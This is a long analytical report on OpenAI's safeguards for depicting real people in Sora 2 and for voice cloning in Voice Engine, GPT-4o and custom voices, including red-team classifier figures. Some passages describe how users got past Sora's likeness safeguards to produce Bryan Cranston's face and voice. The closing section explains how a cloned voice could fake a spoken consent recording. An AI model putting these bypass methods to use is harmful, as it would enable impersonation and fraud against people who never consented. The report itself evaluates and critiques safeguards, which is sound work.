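OpenAI published no pilot results with the announcement and still gave no error rate for the likeness filter. It could have reported how many uploads the testers made, how many videos it removed, and how many complaints came from the people shown. There was also little time to gather such evidence from the wider release, because OpenAI closed Sora's app and website on 26 April, 34 days after the announcement.

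## What did Sora 2 show about the limits on depicting real people?

Before Sora 2, OpenAI had either blocked uploads of real people or taken the uploader's word that everyone in a photo had consented. With Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025, it tried a more careful approach by letting people record themselves in the new Sora app and decide who else could put them in a video. OpenAI called this feature "cameo" and later renamed it "characters".

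### The rules at launch

The app was free at first and opened by invitation to iPhone users in the United States and Canada, after OpenAI's staff had used it for about a week. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the invitations as a way to make sure people joined with their friends, while the system card lists them among the company's safety measures. Invitations could serve both purposes, but having a friend on the app doesn't show that someone will follow the rules.

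Sora 2 usually needed a photo or video from the user to make a recognisable video of a private person, so OpenAI rejected all video uploads and any image of a photorealistic person. This could not protect celebrities, whose faces the model might have learned in training. OpenAI therefore also used software to block both requests for public figures and finished videos that showed real people. It made an exception only for people who had consented through a cameo.

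The upload ban was easier to enforce than the block on public figures, because the software only had to detect a video file or a person in a picture, while blocking public figures required identifying them. This may be why the disputes that followed were about famous people, though private people's complaints were also less likely to reach the news.

OpenAI restricted the first Sora to adults but let teenagers use Sora 2. It applied stricter filters to users it believed were under 18 and limited how others could use their likeness. Adults could not start conversations with these users, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

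### How people gave consent and withdrew it

To make a cameo, users filmed themselves from several angles and recorded themselves speaking, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). OpenAI used the recording to capture their face and voice and to verify their identity. VentureBeat reported that presenters at the launch said verification challenges would prevent impersonation. McKay, in *OpenAI launches Sora 2*, also mentioned liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

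Sora 2's check required people to turn their head and speak, which a copied photo can't do. This was an improvement on the 2022 rule for DALL-E 2, under which anyone could upload a photo copied from Twitter and claim to have consent. But OpenAI did not publish how often impostors passed the check.

According to OpenAI's *Characters*, users then chose who could put them in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see and delete any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. They could also withdraw their permission at any time.

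Withdrawal could not undo everything, because deleting a video from Sora did not remove copies that people had already posted elsewhere, and someone had to notice the video before deleting it. A popular user who had chosen "everyone" might have had thousands of drafts to check.

Choosing that setting also meant agreeing to videos that nobody could foresee. On 5 October, OpenAI announced that users could write instructions restricting how others used their cameos. A user could now rule out violent or political videos, for example. In a post quoted by Creative Bloq, OpenAI said it had heard from many people who wanted to make their cameos available to everyone but keep some control. Creative Bloq also reported that people had quickly found ways around new controls on Sora, though its article was mainly about copyright. According to OpenAI, by March 2026 users could turn on a stricter setting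 that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

### What OpenAI tested

External red teamers tried to make Sora 2 produce sexual, violent, extremist and politically persuasive videos. They also tested uploads, the rules on likeness and the app's safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, lists of blocked words and classifier thresholds.

OpenAI reported that testers in nine countries tried more than 15,000 generations with the first Sora, and it described some of the attacks that worked. For Sora 2, it gave no number of testers, countries or generations and described no successful attacks, so outsiders cannot tell which model it tested more thoroughly.

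OpenAI made better use of the red teamers' prompts this time. It ran thousands of them through a version of Sora 2 that did not refuse requests, graded the resulting videos, and tested whether its safeguards blocked the unsafe ones and let the harmless ones through. The safeguards examined video frames, captions and speech transcripts.

| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content not blocked |
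| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Nudity or sexual content, without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The middle column is recall, which OpenAI labelled "not_unsafe". The last column, "not_overrefuse", measures how well harmless content avoided a false block.

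In these tests, the safeguards missed about 40 in every 1,000 unsafe sexual videos without a likeness and 16 in every 1,000 with one. They also blocked fewer harmless videos in the likeness category, so a stricter threshold alone cannot explain the difference. The classifiers may have been better at these cases, or the test videos may have been easier to judge. OpenAI did not publish the number of videos in each category. If there were 500 unsafe videos with a likeness, the safeguards would have missed eight, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 8 to 30 in every 1,000.

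Most of these recall figures are lower than those OpenAI published for the first Sora, which stopped 97.59% of test samples of nudity and suggestive content and caught 98.23% of deceptive election prompts. This does not mean that Sora 2 was less safe, because its test prompts came from red teaming, while the first Sora's election test used synthetic prompts. The new figures also appear to cover only the checks on finished videos, and OpenAI's checks on prompts would have stopped some requests earlier.

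None of the six categories measured whether Sora 2 blocked videos of real people who had not consented. A video of an actor at a barbecue contains no nudity, violence or hate, but it breaks the rules if the actor never agreed. OpenAI could have tested this by asking for videos of 300 well-known living performers by name. If none of the performers had appeared, the true failure rate for such direct requests would probably have been below 1%.

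### Martin Luther King Jr. and the rules for the dead

People downloaded the app more than a million times in about a week and a half, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App*. Some of them were presumably still waiting for an invitation, but the preview was much larger than DALL-E 2's, which began with at most 400 people. The invitations limited who could make videos, but anyone could watch the ones users posted on other social media.

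Many of these videos showed dead celebrities. Michigan Public described realistic videos of King stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying crude or racist things. Other videos showed Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. MPR News (2025) listed the children's television presenter Fred Rogers and the rapper Tupac Shakur, and *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking.

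Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice joined the appeal and complained that people were using her father's image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, Fortune (2025) reported.

On 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that OpenAI had paused Sora videos of King. According to CP24 (2025), OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* noted that the estates of other historical figures could also ask OpenAI to exclude those figures.

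OpenAI required consent only from living people, according to *OpenAI Tightens Sora Protections to Guard Likenesses and Voices*, so the people who made these videos had not evaded a ban on depicting King. In the system card, however, OpenAI mentioned no exception for the dead. It wrote that Sora 2 would not generate public figures from text and would block real people who had not consented through a cameo.

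Some of the videos may still have broken other rules. For example, a video of King built on a racial stereotype could count as hateful. OpenAI's safeguards had missed about 3% of unsafe videos in its own test for extremism and hate.

Red teaming is poorly suited to finding a problem like this because red teamers mostly look for ways to break the rules, and the rules allowed people to depict King. Before the launch, OpenAI could have learned more by showing a few estates what Sora 2 could do.

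Michigan Public reported that Altman had promised, within days of the launch, to let rights holders opt in to depictions of their likenesses instead of allowing them by default. But the October statement gave estates only a way to opt out. Families therefore have to discover the depictions and ask for help, and some dead people have no active estate to act for them. In California, heirs own the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, but the law varies by state.

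OpenAI still had a good reason not to ban all depictions of historical figures. If every video needed an estate's permission, a family could block a critical documentary or a satire as well as insulting videos.

### Bryan Cranston and the failure of a safeguard

OpenAI had required living people's consent from the start, but users could generate the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his. Cranston complained to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces.

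OpenAI expressed regret for what the statement called "unintentional generations". It said it had strengthened safeguards for people who had not opted in, and it promised to respond quickly to complaints. The union said the company had apologised, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

The statement did not explain how users got past the safeguard or give a failure rate before or after the fix. Users may have typed Cranston's name, which would mean OpenAI had missed one of the most obvious tests, or they may have described him indirectly, which would be the same kind of weakness that red teamers found in DALL-E 3.

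An actor's voice may have been especially hard to block. In its launch note, OpenAI wrote that it scanned transcripts of the generated speech and blocked music that imitated living artists, but conceded that perfect protection was difficult. A transcript doesn't record how a voice sounds, so scanning it would not reveal an imitation.

Nine days after the joint statement, OpenAI let people in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea join without an invitation for a limited time, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. The part of OpenAI's announcement that BGR quoted did not mention the safeguards. The complaints had helped OpenAI see what to fix, but it needed a new test to show that the fixes worked.

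OpenAI also extended cameos to pets, toys and drawings that month, as eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* (2025) reported. Most of these have no likeness rights, so the change was a low-risk way to make the feature more useful.

### Photos of family and friends

From 23 March 2026, users could animate photos of family and friends by declaring that everyone shown had consented. This protected people much less than a cameo, where the person depicted gave consent personally, could see every draft and could withdraw. OpenAI described no similar way for someone without a Sora account to find out that a friend or relative had animated their photo.

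OpenAI partly offset this with stricter limits and a compulsory watermark. At launch, every Sora 2 video carried a visible watermark, but by March OpenAI wrote only that "many outputs" did.

OpenAI published no new test results with the change. A useful test would have compared how often the safeguards blocked humiliating videos made from uploaded photos and from cameos, because someone who uploads a photo without permission is more likely to want such a video.

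### Why did OpenAI close Sora?

The day after it published the new rule on photos, OpenAI announced that it was ending Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the API.

OpenAI gave little explanation in its first public message, but the reported reasons were computing power and money. MacRumors, citing The Information, reported that Altman told employees that closing Sora would free resources for the company's next models. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI wanted to use the capacity for coding tools and business customers. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was moving resources to more profitable investments. A spokesperson told Axios that Sora's researchers would keep working on simulating the world, now to advance robotics.

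The decision also ended a partnership with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion and license its characters for Sora, according to Infobae's *Hollywood sería el próximo destino de Sora* (2026). Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation and shift its priorities (Associated Press, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026).

A lack of computing capacity explains Sora's closure much better than safety does. A company might prefer a commercial explanation to admitting that its product was unsafe, but OpenAI's actions also suggest that safety wasn't the main reason. It had just made it easier to animate real people, which would be strange if it was about to withdraw Sora because of deepfakes. It also planned to keep the API open for five months after the app closed, though this is weaker evidence because the app had a public feed and may have posed more risk.

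The disputes may still have contributed indirectly. MacRumors wrote that the restrictions on celebrities had reduced interest in the app. If so, the restrictions made Sora harder to justify when computing power was scarce. But MacRumors gave no figures to separate their effect from the normal decline in interest as a novelty fades.

The closure could also make it harder to learn from Sora 2. OpenAI said it would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. Unless the company kept its own counts, nobody will be able to measure how often users depicted people without consent.

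### Talks about bringing Sora back

In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing Sora with a startup that makes video tools for filmmakers. The startup's founders are Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of the film studio DreamWorks; Bill Peebles, who led Sora's research at OpenAI; and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The startup had earlier planned to train its own video models, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*.

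Infobae reported on 13 October that OpenAI would receive a stake in the startup if the talks succeeded, but the companies had not announced a deal. It was unclear whether the startup would get Sora's weights, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), but even without them it would get enough access to customise the model substantially.

With the weights, the startup could run Sora without OpenAI's filters. OpenAI had enforced the upload ban, the block on public figures and the consent checks through the service around the model, so the startup would have to build its own versions or do without them. Consent might be easier to establish in filmmaking than in the app, because studios normally have contracts with the actors they film.

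## Why did OpenAI keep Voice Engine in a small preview in 2024?

OpenAI announced Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, six weeks after it first showed Sora, and did not commit to releasing Voice Engine widely. Many people had already heard the model, because it supplied ChatGPT's voices. OpenAI restricted only voice cloning, which was available to about ten developers.

### Copying a voice from 15 seconds

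OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts. The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make when reading a given text, across many voices, accents and speaking styles. To copy a voice, a user supplies a 15-second sample, its transcript and a new text. The model then speaks the new text in a voice like the speaker's.

The sample therefore works much like a prompt. OpenAI doesn't adjust the model for each speaker, so engineers don't have to prepare new voices and staff have no training run to inspect. In *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake described reading a paragraph aloud at a small meeting about a year before the announcement. Soon the room's speakers were playing her voice saying things she had never said.

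Earlier cloning systems needed much longer samples, according to *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease* (O'Brien, 2024). This gave private people some protection, since an impostor could find hours of a president's speech but perhaps only a voicemail greeting from a neighbour. Voice Engine needs 15 seconds of speech, about 40 words at an ordinary pace, so a greeting or a short clip on social media may now be enough. The speaker doesn't have to help or even know, and listening to a recording can't reveal whether they agreed to its use.

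### What OpenAI released and what it held back

OpenAI built the first version of Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested it internally on public and private voice samples. It then made different voices available to different groups.

| Date | Who had access | Voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers | Five preset voices |
| September 2023 | Spotify, in a pilot | Podcast hosts' own voices |
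| November 2023 | Developers | Six preset voices |
| Late 2023 | A small group of partners | Speakers who had consented |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) warned that people could use the company's voice technology to impersonate public figures or commit fraud. OpenAI gave this risk as its reason for limiting the technology to voice chat, with voices from actors it had worked with directly. It began choosing the actors in May 2023 with help from talent agencies and casting directors.

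A scammer can still use a preset voice to pose as a bank clerk, for example, but not as the listener's daughter. Most people who want an article read aloud don't much mind whose voice reads it. The presets therefore offered much of the benefit with little risk of impersonation. In June 2024, OpenAI said it would also limit the speech of GPT-4o, its newer model, to preset voices.

Developers could not easily tell from the preset voices how little audio the model needed. Willison (2024), who had built a tool on the developer service, was surprised to learn in June that its voices came from 15-second samples.

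OpenAI later said it began private tests with partners in late 2023, but Spotify was already using the technology that September to translate podcasts in the hosts' own voices. At least one outside company was therefore using OpenAI's voice cloning by the time ChatGPT's voice feature launched.

### What the partners used it for

The best-documented user is Alexis Bogan, a 21-year-old from Rhode Island. In August 2023, surgeons removed a tumour pressing on her brain stem. The operation damaged her vocal cords and tongue muscles, and even her family struggled to understand her. Bogan found a suitable recording of her old voice in a school video, made a few years earlier, of her explaining how to make a pasta salad. Her doctors at Lifespan, a hospital group, gave Voice Engine 15 seconds of it.

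In April 2024 they gave Bogan a phone app that only she can use. She types a sentence and the app speaks it in her teenage voice. By May she was using it about 40 times a day, to order food, ask for help in shops and talk to her father, who has hearing loss. The doctors kept the sample short because a future patient's only recording might be a voicemail left for a relative.

HeyGen, which makes videos with artificial presenters, used Voice Engine to translate what a speaker said while keeping the speaker's voice and accent. Livox, which makes communication devices for people who can't speak, used it to let them choose a voice that suited them and keep it when they changed languages.

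Parmy Olson objected in her Bloomberg Opinion column, *OpenAI Can Clone Voices. That Doesn’t Mean It Should*, that several of these uses don't require copying anyone's voice. This is a fair point about Livox, whose users needed a wide choice of voices rather than a particular living person's. It is much weaker for Bogan. She could have ordered her coffee with a stock voice, but she told O'Brien that losing her own had felt like losing part of her identity.

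### The rules for partners

OpenAI's partners had to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or legal right. The National (2024) reported that OpenAI also barred them from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the system.

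The ban on tools for individual users was probably the most effective of these rules. An organisation known to OpenAI had to set up each voice, so someone couldn't simply upload a clip of a former partner. Bogan's doctors, for instance, knew whose voice was in the pasta video and who would use the copy.

The consent rule depended on how carefully each partner applied it. Olson gave an example from HeyGen, which had its own cloning tool. Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian YouTuber, discovered hundreds of videos on a Chinese app that used her body and voice without her permission. One carried HeyGen's watermark, although HeyGen's website said it required consent. The videos show that a consent rule had failed at a company OpenAI trusted to apply one, though Olson did not report that anyone had used Voice Engine to make them.

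If a partner honestly discloses that a voice is AI-generated, listeners know immediately. The watermark was inaudible and let OpenAI determine later whether its system had made a recording, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It therefore couldn't warn a parent during a call in which a scammer used a clone of their child's voice to beg for money.

### The two safeguards OpenAI wanted before a broad release

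OpenAI wrote that any broad release of synthetic voices should come with a way to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice. It also wanted a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. It had not finished either. In May 2024 Jeff Harris, who led the product, told O'Brien that the next step was to develop a secure tool that would let users copy only their own voice.

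OpenAI did not explain how such a tool would work. It could show the user a random sentence, record them reading it, and compare the recording with the sample. An impostor could beat this by having another company's cloning tool read the sentence. OpenAI was worried enough about cloned voices to urge banks to stop using voice authentication, yet it planned to use a version of it for Voice Engine. The weakness matters less here because an impostor who can already produce a convincing clone has little need for Voice Engine. The check would mainly have to stop people who had only an old recording of their victim, and a random sentence does that fairly well.

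The check would also stop some patients from using Voice Engine. Harris acknowledged that it could limit someone like Bogan, who lost her speech suddenly and might not be able to read a sentence in a voice that matched her old recording. OpenAI's answer was to build close relationships with medical providers and give them freer access.

The list had a different weakness, which was that it protected only prominent people. Olson argued that voice cloning would harm ordinary people more than celebrities. Adding everyone to the list would block too many innocent speakers. If the software wrongly matched a speaker to a listed voice once in 100,000 comparisons, and these errors were independent, a list of 1,000 voices would block about 1% of innocent speakers from using their own voices. A list of 100,000 voices would block 63%. Ordinary people, such as a neighbour or a school principal, therefore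 have to rely on the speaker check.

### Did the Biden robocall justify the decision?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), and told people to save their vote for November. Fortune (2024) reported that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the call.

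The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, responded on 8 February by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on unwanted calls. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that robocalls using these voices remained legal under the same restrictions as other calls with artificial or recorded voices, although the FCC announced that the ruling made them illegal.

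In May the FCC (2024) proposed fining Kramer $6 million for making the calls appear to come from a well-known local consultant's number, and in September it ordered him to pay. A caller who had hired a human impressionist and faked the number in the same way could have faced the same penalty. The company that carried the calls had also given their caller ID the highest trust rating, which made other phone companies less likely to notice the false number.

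The robocall is strong evidence that someone would use a cloned voice to interfere with an election. It also shows that a low rate of misuse doesn't necessarily make a voice system safe, since one short recording reached thousands of people. The FCC did not order Kramer to pay until eight months after the primary.

The robocall is a less conclusive argument, though, for limiting the preview to ten partners. A working no-go list would almost certainly include a sitting president, so the robocall mainly supports waiting until that list was ready. The election also doesn't explain how long OpenAI waited, because it did not offer custom voices more widely until more than a year after the November vote.

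### Fraud and bank logins

Ordinary people faced different risks from voice cloning. In announcing its February ruling, the FCC (2024) said criminals were using AI-generated voices to extort vulnerable families. Schaake described calls in which a parent hears what sounds like their child in trouble. O'Brien reported that authorities in Maryland had charged a high school's athletic director with faking a recording of the principal making racist remarks.

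None of these accounts included a count of such crimes. A reliable count would have been hard to make, because a frightened parent often can't tell a cloned voice from an actor or a bad phone line. The evidence available in March 2024 showed that the harm was real and serious, but not how common it was.

OpenAI was particularly worried that cloned voices could get past the voice checks that protect some bank accounts, according to WRAL TechWire's *OpenAI Unveils Artificial Intelligence Technology That Re-Creates Human Voices*, a republished New York Times report. The US Senate Banking Committee had already raised the same concern with major banks in May 2023, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI is acting responsibly*.

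OpenAI could have made this reason much more persuasive by cloning the voices of a hundred volunteers, testing the clones on voice authentication at a few banks that gave permission, and publishing how many got through. If most had, banks would have had an urgent reason to change their systems. Instead, OpenAI only recommended that banks phase out voice authentication, and it did not say how far they had to get before it would release Voice Engine.

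OpenAI also wrote that previewing Voice Engine without releasing it widely was in line with its voluntary commitments on AI safety. It did not say which commitment applied or what that commitment required, so the statement explains little about the decision.

### What could the preview measure?

OpenAI said the results of its small tests would help it decide whether and how to release Voice Engine at scale. But neither its March announcement nor its longer account in June included a misuse rate or a test of any safeguard. For DALL-E 2, it had at least published how many images its systems flagged.

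Outsiders could have learned almost nothing about public misuse from the preview's misuse rate, because participants such as a hospital were unlikely to fake a president's voice. The preview was much better at revealing benefits. Bogan could report mispronounced words and missing intonation, and her doctors could ask for changes.

OpenAI could have tested its safeguards without admitting any new users. In *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI reported that an early classifier recognised about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It also said it had added a watermark to Voice Engine, but gave no figures for the watermark.

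OpenAI needed to test whether Voice Engine's watermark would survive a phone call and re-recording. Phone calls remove much of the detail in a sound, and investigators of a robocall may have only a recording of a voicemail. OpenAI could have sent 1,000 watermarked clips through ordinary phone lines, re-recorded them, and published how many it could still identify. It would also have needed to run the detector on genuine speech, because a false match could discredit a real recording.

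OpenAI said in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had continued to study the accuracy and reliability of its watermarks, including Voice Engine's, but it still gave no results. In July 2026 it added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, to supported audio and let the public check those files with OpenAI's verification tool.

### The plan for 100 developers

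Earlier in March 2024, OpenAI told reporters it planned to give Voice Engine to as many as 100 developers through an application process, according to the Bloomberg report. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had dropped that plan, and about ten developers had access. A spokesperson said the company had scaled back after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives.

Calcalist, citing OpenAI's website, also reported that OpenAI had planned a pilot for developers that month, but OpenAI did not mention the plan in its announcement. Bloomberg's account is better evidence because its reporters cited both the earlier briefing and a spokesperson who confirmed the change.

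OpenAI also applied to trademark the name Voice Engine just over a week before the announcement, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). This fits with a planned launch, but companies often register names well before they sell anything. Harris told The New York Times that OpenAI had no immediate plans to make money from the technology.

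The timing weakens OpenAI's public reasons. When OpenAI told reporters about the larger launch, it already knew about the Biden robocall in January, the FCC's ruling in February and the election later that year. By its own account, the new factor in March was the feedback. Policymakers had seen demonstrations since the previous summer, but a specific launch plan may have drawn firmer objections. OpenAI did not publish the feedback, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone raised a new risk or persuaded the company to take a known one more seriously.

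It is also hard to say how much riskier the larger launch would have been. A hundred developers is a small number, but each could have had thousands of customers, and Bloomberg did not report whether these developers would have worked under the same rules as the first ten.

### Caution or publicity?

Andrew Grotto, a security fellow at Stanford who had worked on cybersecurity policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, thought OpenAI was right to wait for more safeguards (Wright, 2024, *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*). OpenAI's own standard supports this view, because the company had named two safeguards that a broad release needed and had finished neither. Most users also lost little from the delay, because they still had the preset voices.

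The small preview had a greater downside for some patients. Rohaid Ali, one of Bogan's doctors, said that millions of people with strokes, throat cancer or neurodegenerative diseases could benefit, but the Lifespan pilot could reach very few of them. This is a good argument for admitting more hospitals, which can check a patient's identity and consent, but a much weaker one for releasing Voice Engine to everyone.

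Critics suspected OpenAI was advertising its restraint. Calcalist called the announcement "a theater of responsibility" and pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 despite known problems with bias, copyright and consent. It considered the line OpenAI drew at voice cloning "almost random".

It was reasonable to treat voices more strictly than photos, because banks and families use voices to recognise people over the phone, while few people would send money because of a still photograph. The comparison with DALL-E 2 is still partly fair, since OpenAI had taken users' word that the people in their photos consented.

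Olson compared the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model it partly withheld in February 2019 because of possible misuse. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In those nine months, it became a for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Olson thought OpenAI might release Voice Engine in the same way later in 2024.

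OpenAI waited 21 months before offering custom voices even to eligible customers. It probably would not have given up sales for that long just to get a favourable headline. The announcement was still good publicity. OpenAI played Bloomberg's reporters a clip of Altman's cloned voice that they could not distinguish from his real one, and its examples were all of people the technology could help. It could have warned banks about voice cloning without the clip or the examples, although a convincing demonstration probably made the warning harder to ignore.

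Schaake's objection was more practical. She thought the risks were already clear without a limited test, and she wanted independent assessments of every company, including those less willing to wait. An outside assessor could have tried to clone strangers' voices despite the speaker check, checked whether the no-go list blocked recordings of famous people, and tested whether the watermark survived a phone call. OpenAI could have arranged these tests while keeping Voice Engine closed to the public.

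## Has voice cloning been opened up since?

OpenAI now sells the voice cloning that it previewed with about ten developers in 2024, but it still chooses who can buy it. In October 2026 it also began letting any developer create a new voice from a written description. Between the preview and these products, OpenAI released a model that sometimes copied the user's voice.

### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

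ChatGPT's first voice feature generated a text answer, and Voice Engine converted it to speech. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, used a single neural network for both speech input and output. It responded in about a third of a second on average, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

The model produced speech piece by piece, basing each piece on everything already in the conversation. OpenAI put a sample of the preset voice at the start and trained the model to answer in that voice. But the conversation also contained the user's speech, and in rare cases during testing the model answered in a voice like the user's without being asked. In one test, it shouted "No!" and continued in the user's voice, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*.

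Training alone was therefore not enough to keep GPT-4o to its preset voices. OpenAI added a classifier that checked the speech as the model produced it and stopped the output if the voice didn't match the chosen preset. The classifier had 100% recall, with a precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages. The test included other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt.

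OpenAI did not publish the number of clips, and it counted only "meaningful" deviations from the preset voice, without defining the term. If there were 300 deviations and the classifier caught them all, its true miss rate could still be up to about 1%. Even then, if the model copied a user's voice in one conversation in 10,000, the classifier would miss a copied voice in only about one conversation in a million. False alarms were more of a nuisance, because they ended the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

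This is much better evidence than OpenAI gave for any of Voice Engine's safeguards, partly because the classifier had an easier task: it only had to compare the output with one known voice. In a cloning service the customer supplies the voice, so a similar classifier could confirm that the output matched that voice but not that the speaker had consented.

OpenAI also used Voice Engine to test GPT-4o, having it read test questions in the voices of 27 English speakers from many countries. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's safety behaviour did not vary with the voice, but warned that generated speech could lack features of real users' audio, such as background noise and people talking over each other.

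OpenAI kept the limit to preset voices for GPT-Live, which replaced ChatGPT's earlier voice models in July 2026. Users choose from nine voices, and safeguards are meant to stop the model from imitating a real person, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Red teamers found that the model followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation even without the surrounding safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). This may be an improvement on GPT-4o, but outsiders can't compare the two models because OpenAI gave no figure for the finding.

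### The "Sky" dispute

A preset voice can also raise concerns about its likeness to a real person's. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it used Sky, one of the five voices it had given ChatGPT in September 2023. Many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*, and Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

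A week later, OpenAI withdrew Sky. Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, that she had refused, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI replied that Sky was another professional actress speaking in her natural voice, and that it had never meant the voice to resemble Johansson's. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson.

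If OpenAI's account is right, nobody cloned Johansson, and the person who recorded Sky had consented, so the voice would have passed a check on the speaker's consent. In March, OpenAI had proposed a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Such a list might have blocked Sky, but that would have prevented an actress from selling the use of her own voice. OpenAI would also have had to decide how similar is too similar, and it had not published a threshold.

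### From preview to product

Voice Engine was still in a limited preview with trusted partners in March 2025, almost a year after its announcement, according to Best of AI's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025), a summary of a TechCrunch article. BGR also noted that year that OpenAI had not added the tool to ChatGPT or released it separately.

On 22 December 2025, Salama announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, so some customers must already have had it. The post did not mention Voice Engine or the preview. The intended uses had also changed. In 2024 OpenAI had publicised the story of a patient who got her voice back and a device for people who can't speak. Salama described customer support agents and brand voices for companies.

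OpenAI limited Custom Voices to "eligible customers", and Salama gave safe use as the reason. The post did not define eligibility and directed interested companies to their account director or the sales team. OpenAI gave similar directions nine months later in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). OpenAI's developer changelog has no entry between mid-January and early November 2026 announcing that more customers can clone voices from recordings.

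Choosing customers individually offers some protection, as it did in the preview, because OpenAI knows who they are. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI examines how a company obtains consent or mainly whether the company is a serious buyer.

### Recording a speaker's consent

According to OpenAI's guide to custom voices as of October 2026, an eligible customer needs two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice" and then gives consent for OpenAI to make a synthetic model of it. OpenAI supplies the sentence in 16 languages and rejects recordings that don't match the script.

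The second recording is the sample the model copies. It must come from the same speaker as the first, or OpenAI rejects the request. It can last up to 60 seconds, and for GPT-Live it must last at least ten seconds and include at least five seconds of speech. Each organisation can make up to 20 voices this way.

Requiring the speaker to record a specific sentence is a real improvement on 2024, when OpenAI relied on its partners to obtain consent. A voicemail greeting or an old interview isn't enough to clone someone's voice, because hardly anyone has said the required sentence by chance. The sentence also makes clear to the speaker that the recording is for a synthetic voice.

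The consent sentence doesn't state what the voice will say or which company will use it. An actor might record it for an airline's booking line and later hear a clone of their voice in a political advertisement. The consent recording doesn't forbid this, though the actor's contract with the airline might. People who made a cameo for Sora 2 had more control because they could see every draft and withdraw their permission. OpenAI's guide mentions revoked voices but doesn't explain how a speaker can have one revoked.

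A fixed sentence is also easier to reuse than a random one. Once the actor has recorded it, anyone who obtains the file has a genuine consent recording that names no customer or date. OpenAI does not accept a stored consent from another project, but the guide describes no check for someone uploading the same file again. Requiring a new random sentence for each request would make an old recording useless.

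#### Can spoken consent be faked?

An impostor could use another company's cloning tool to generate the consent sentence in a victim's voice. According to OpenAI's *Create voice consent*, the customer uploads consent as an ordinary audio file, so the speaker doesn't have to record it live. If the impostor made the voice sample with the same tool, the two recordings could match well when compared, even though the victim had said neither.

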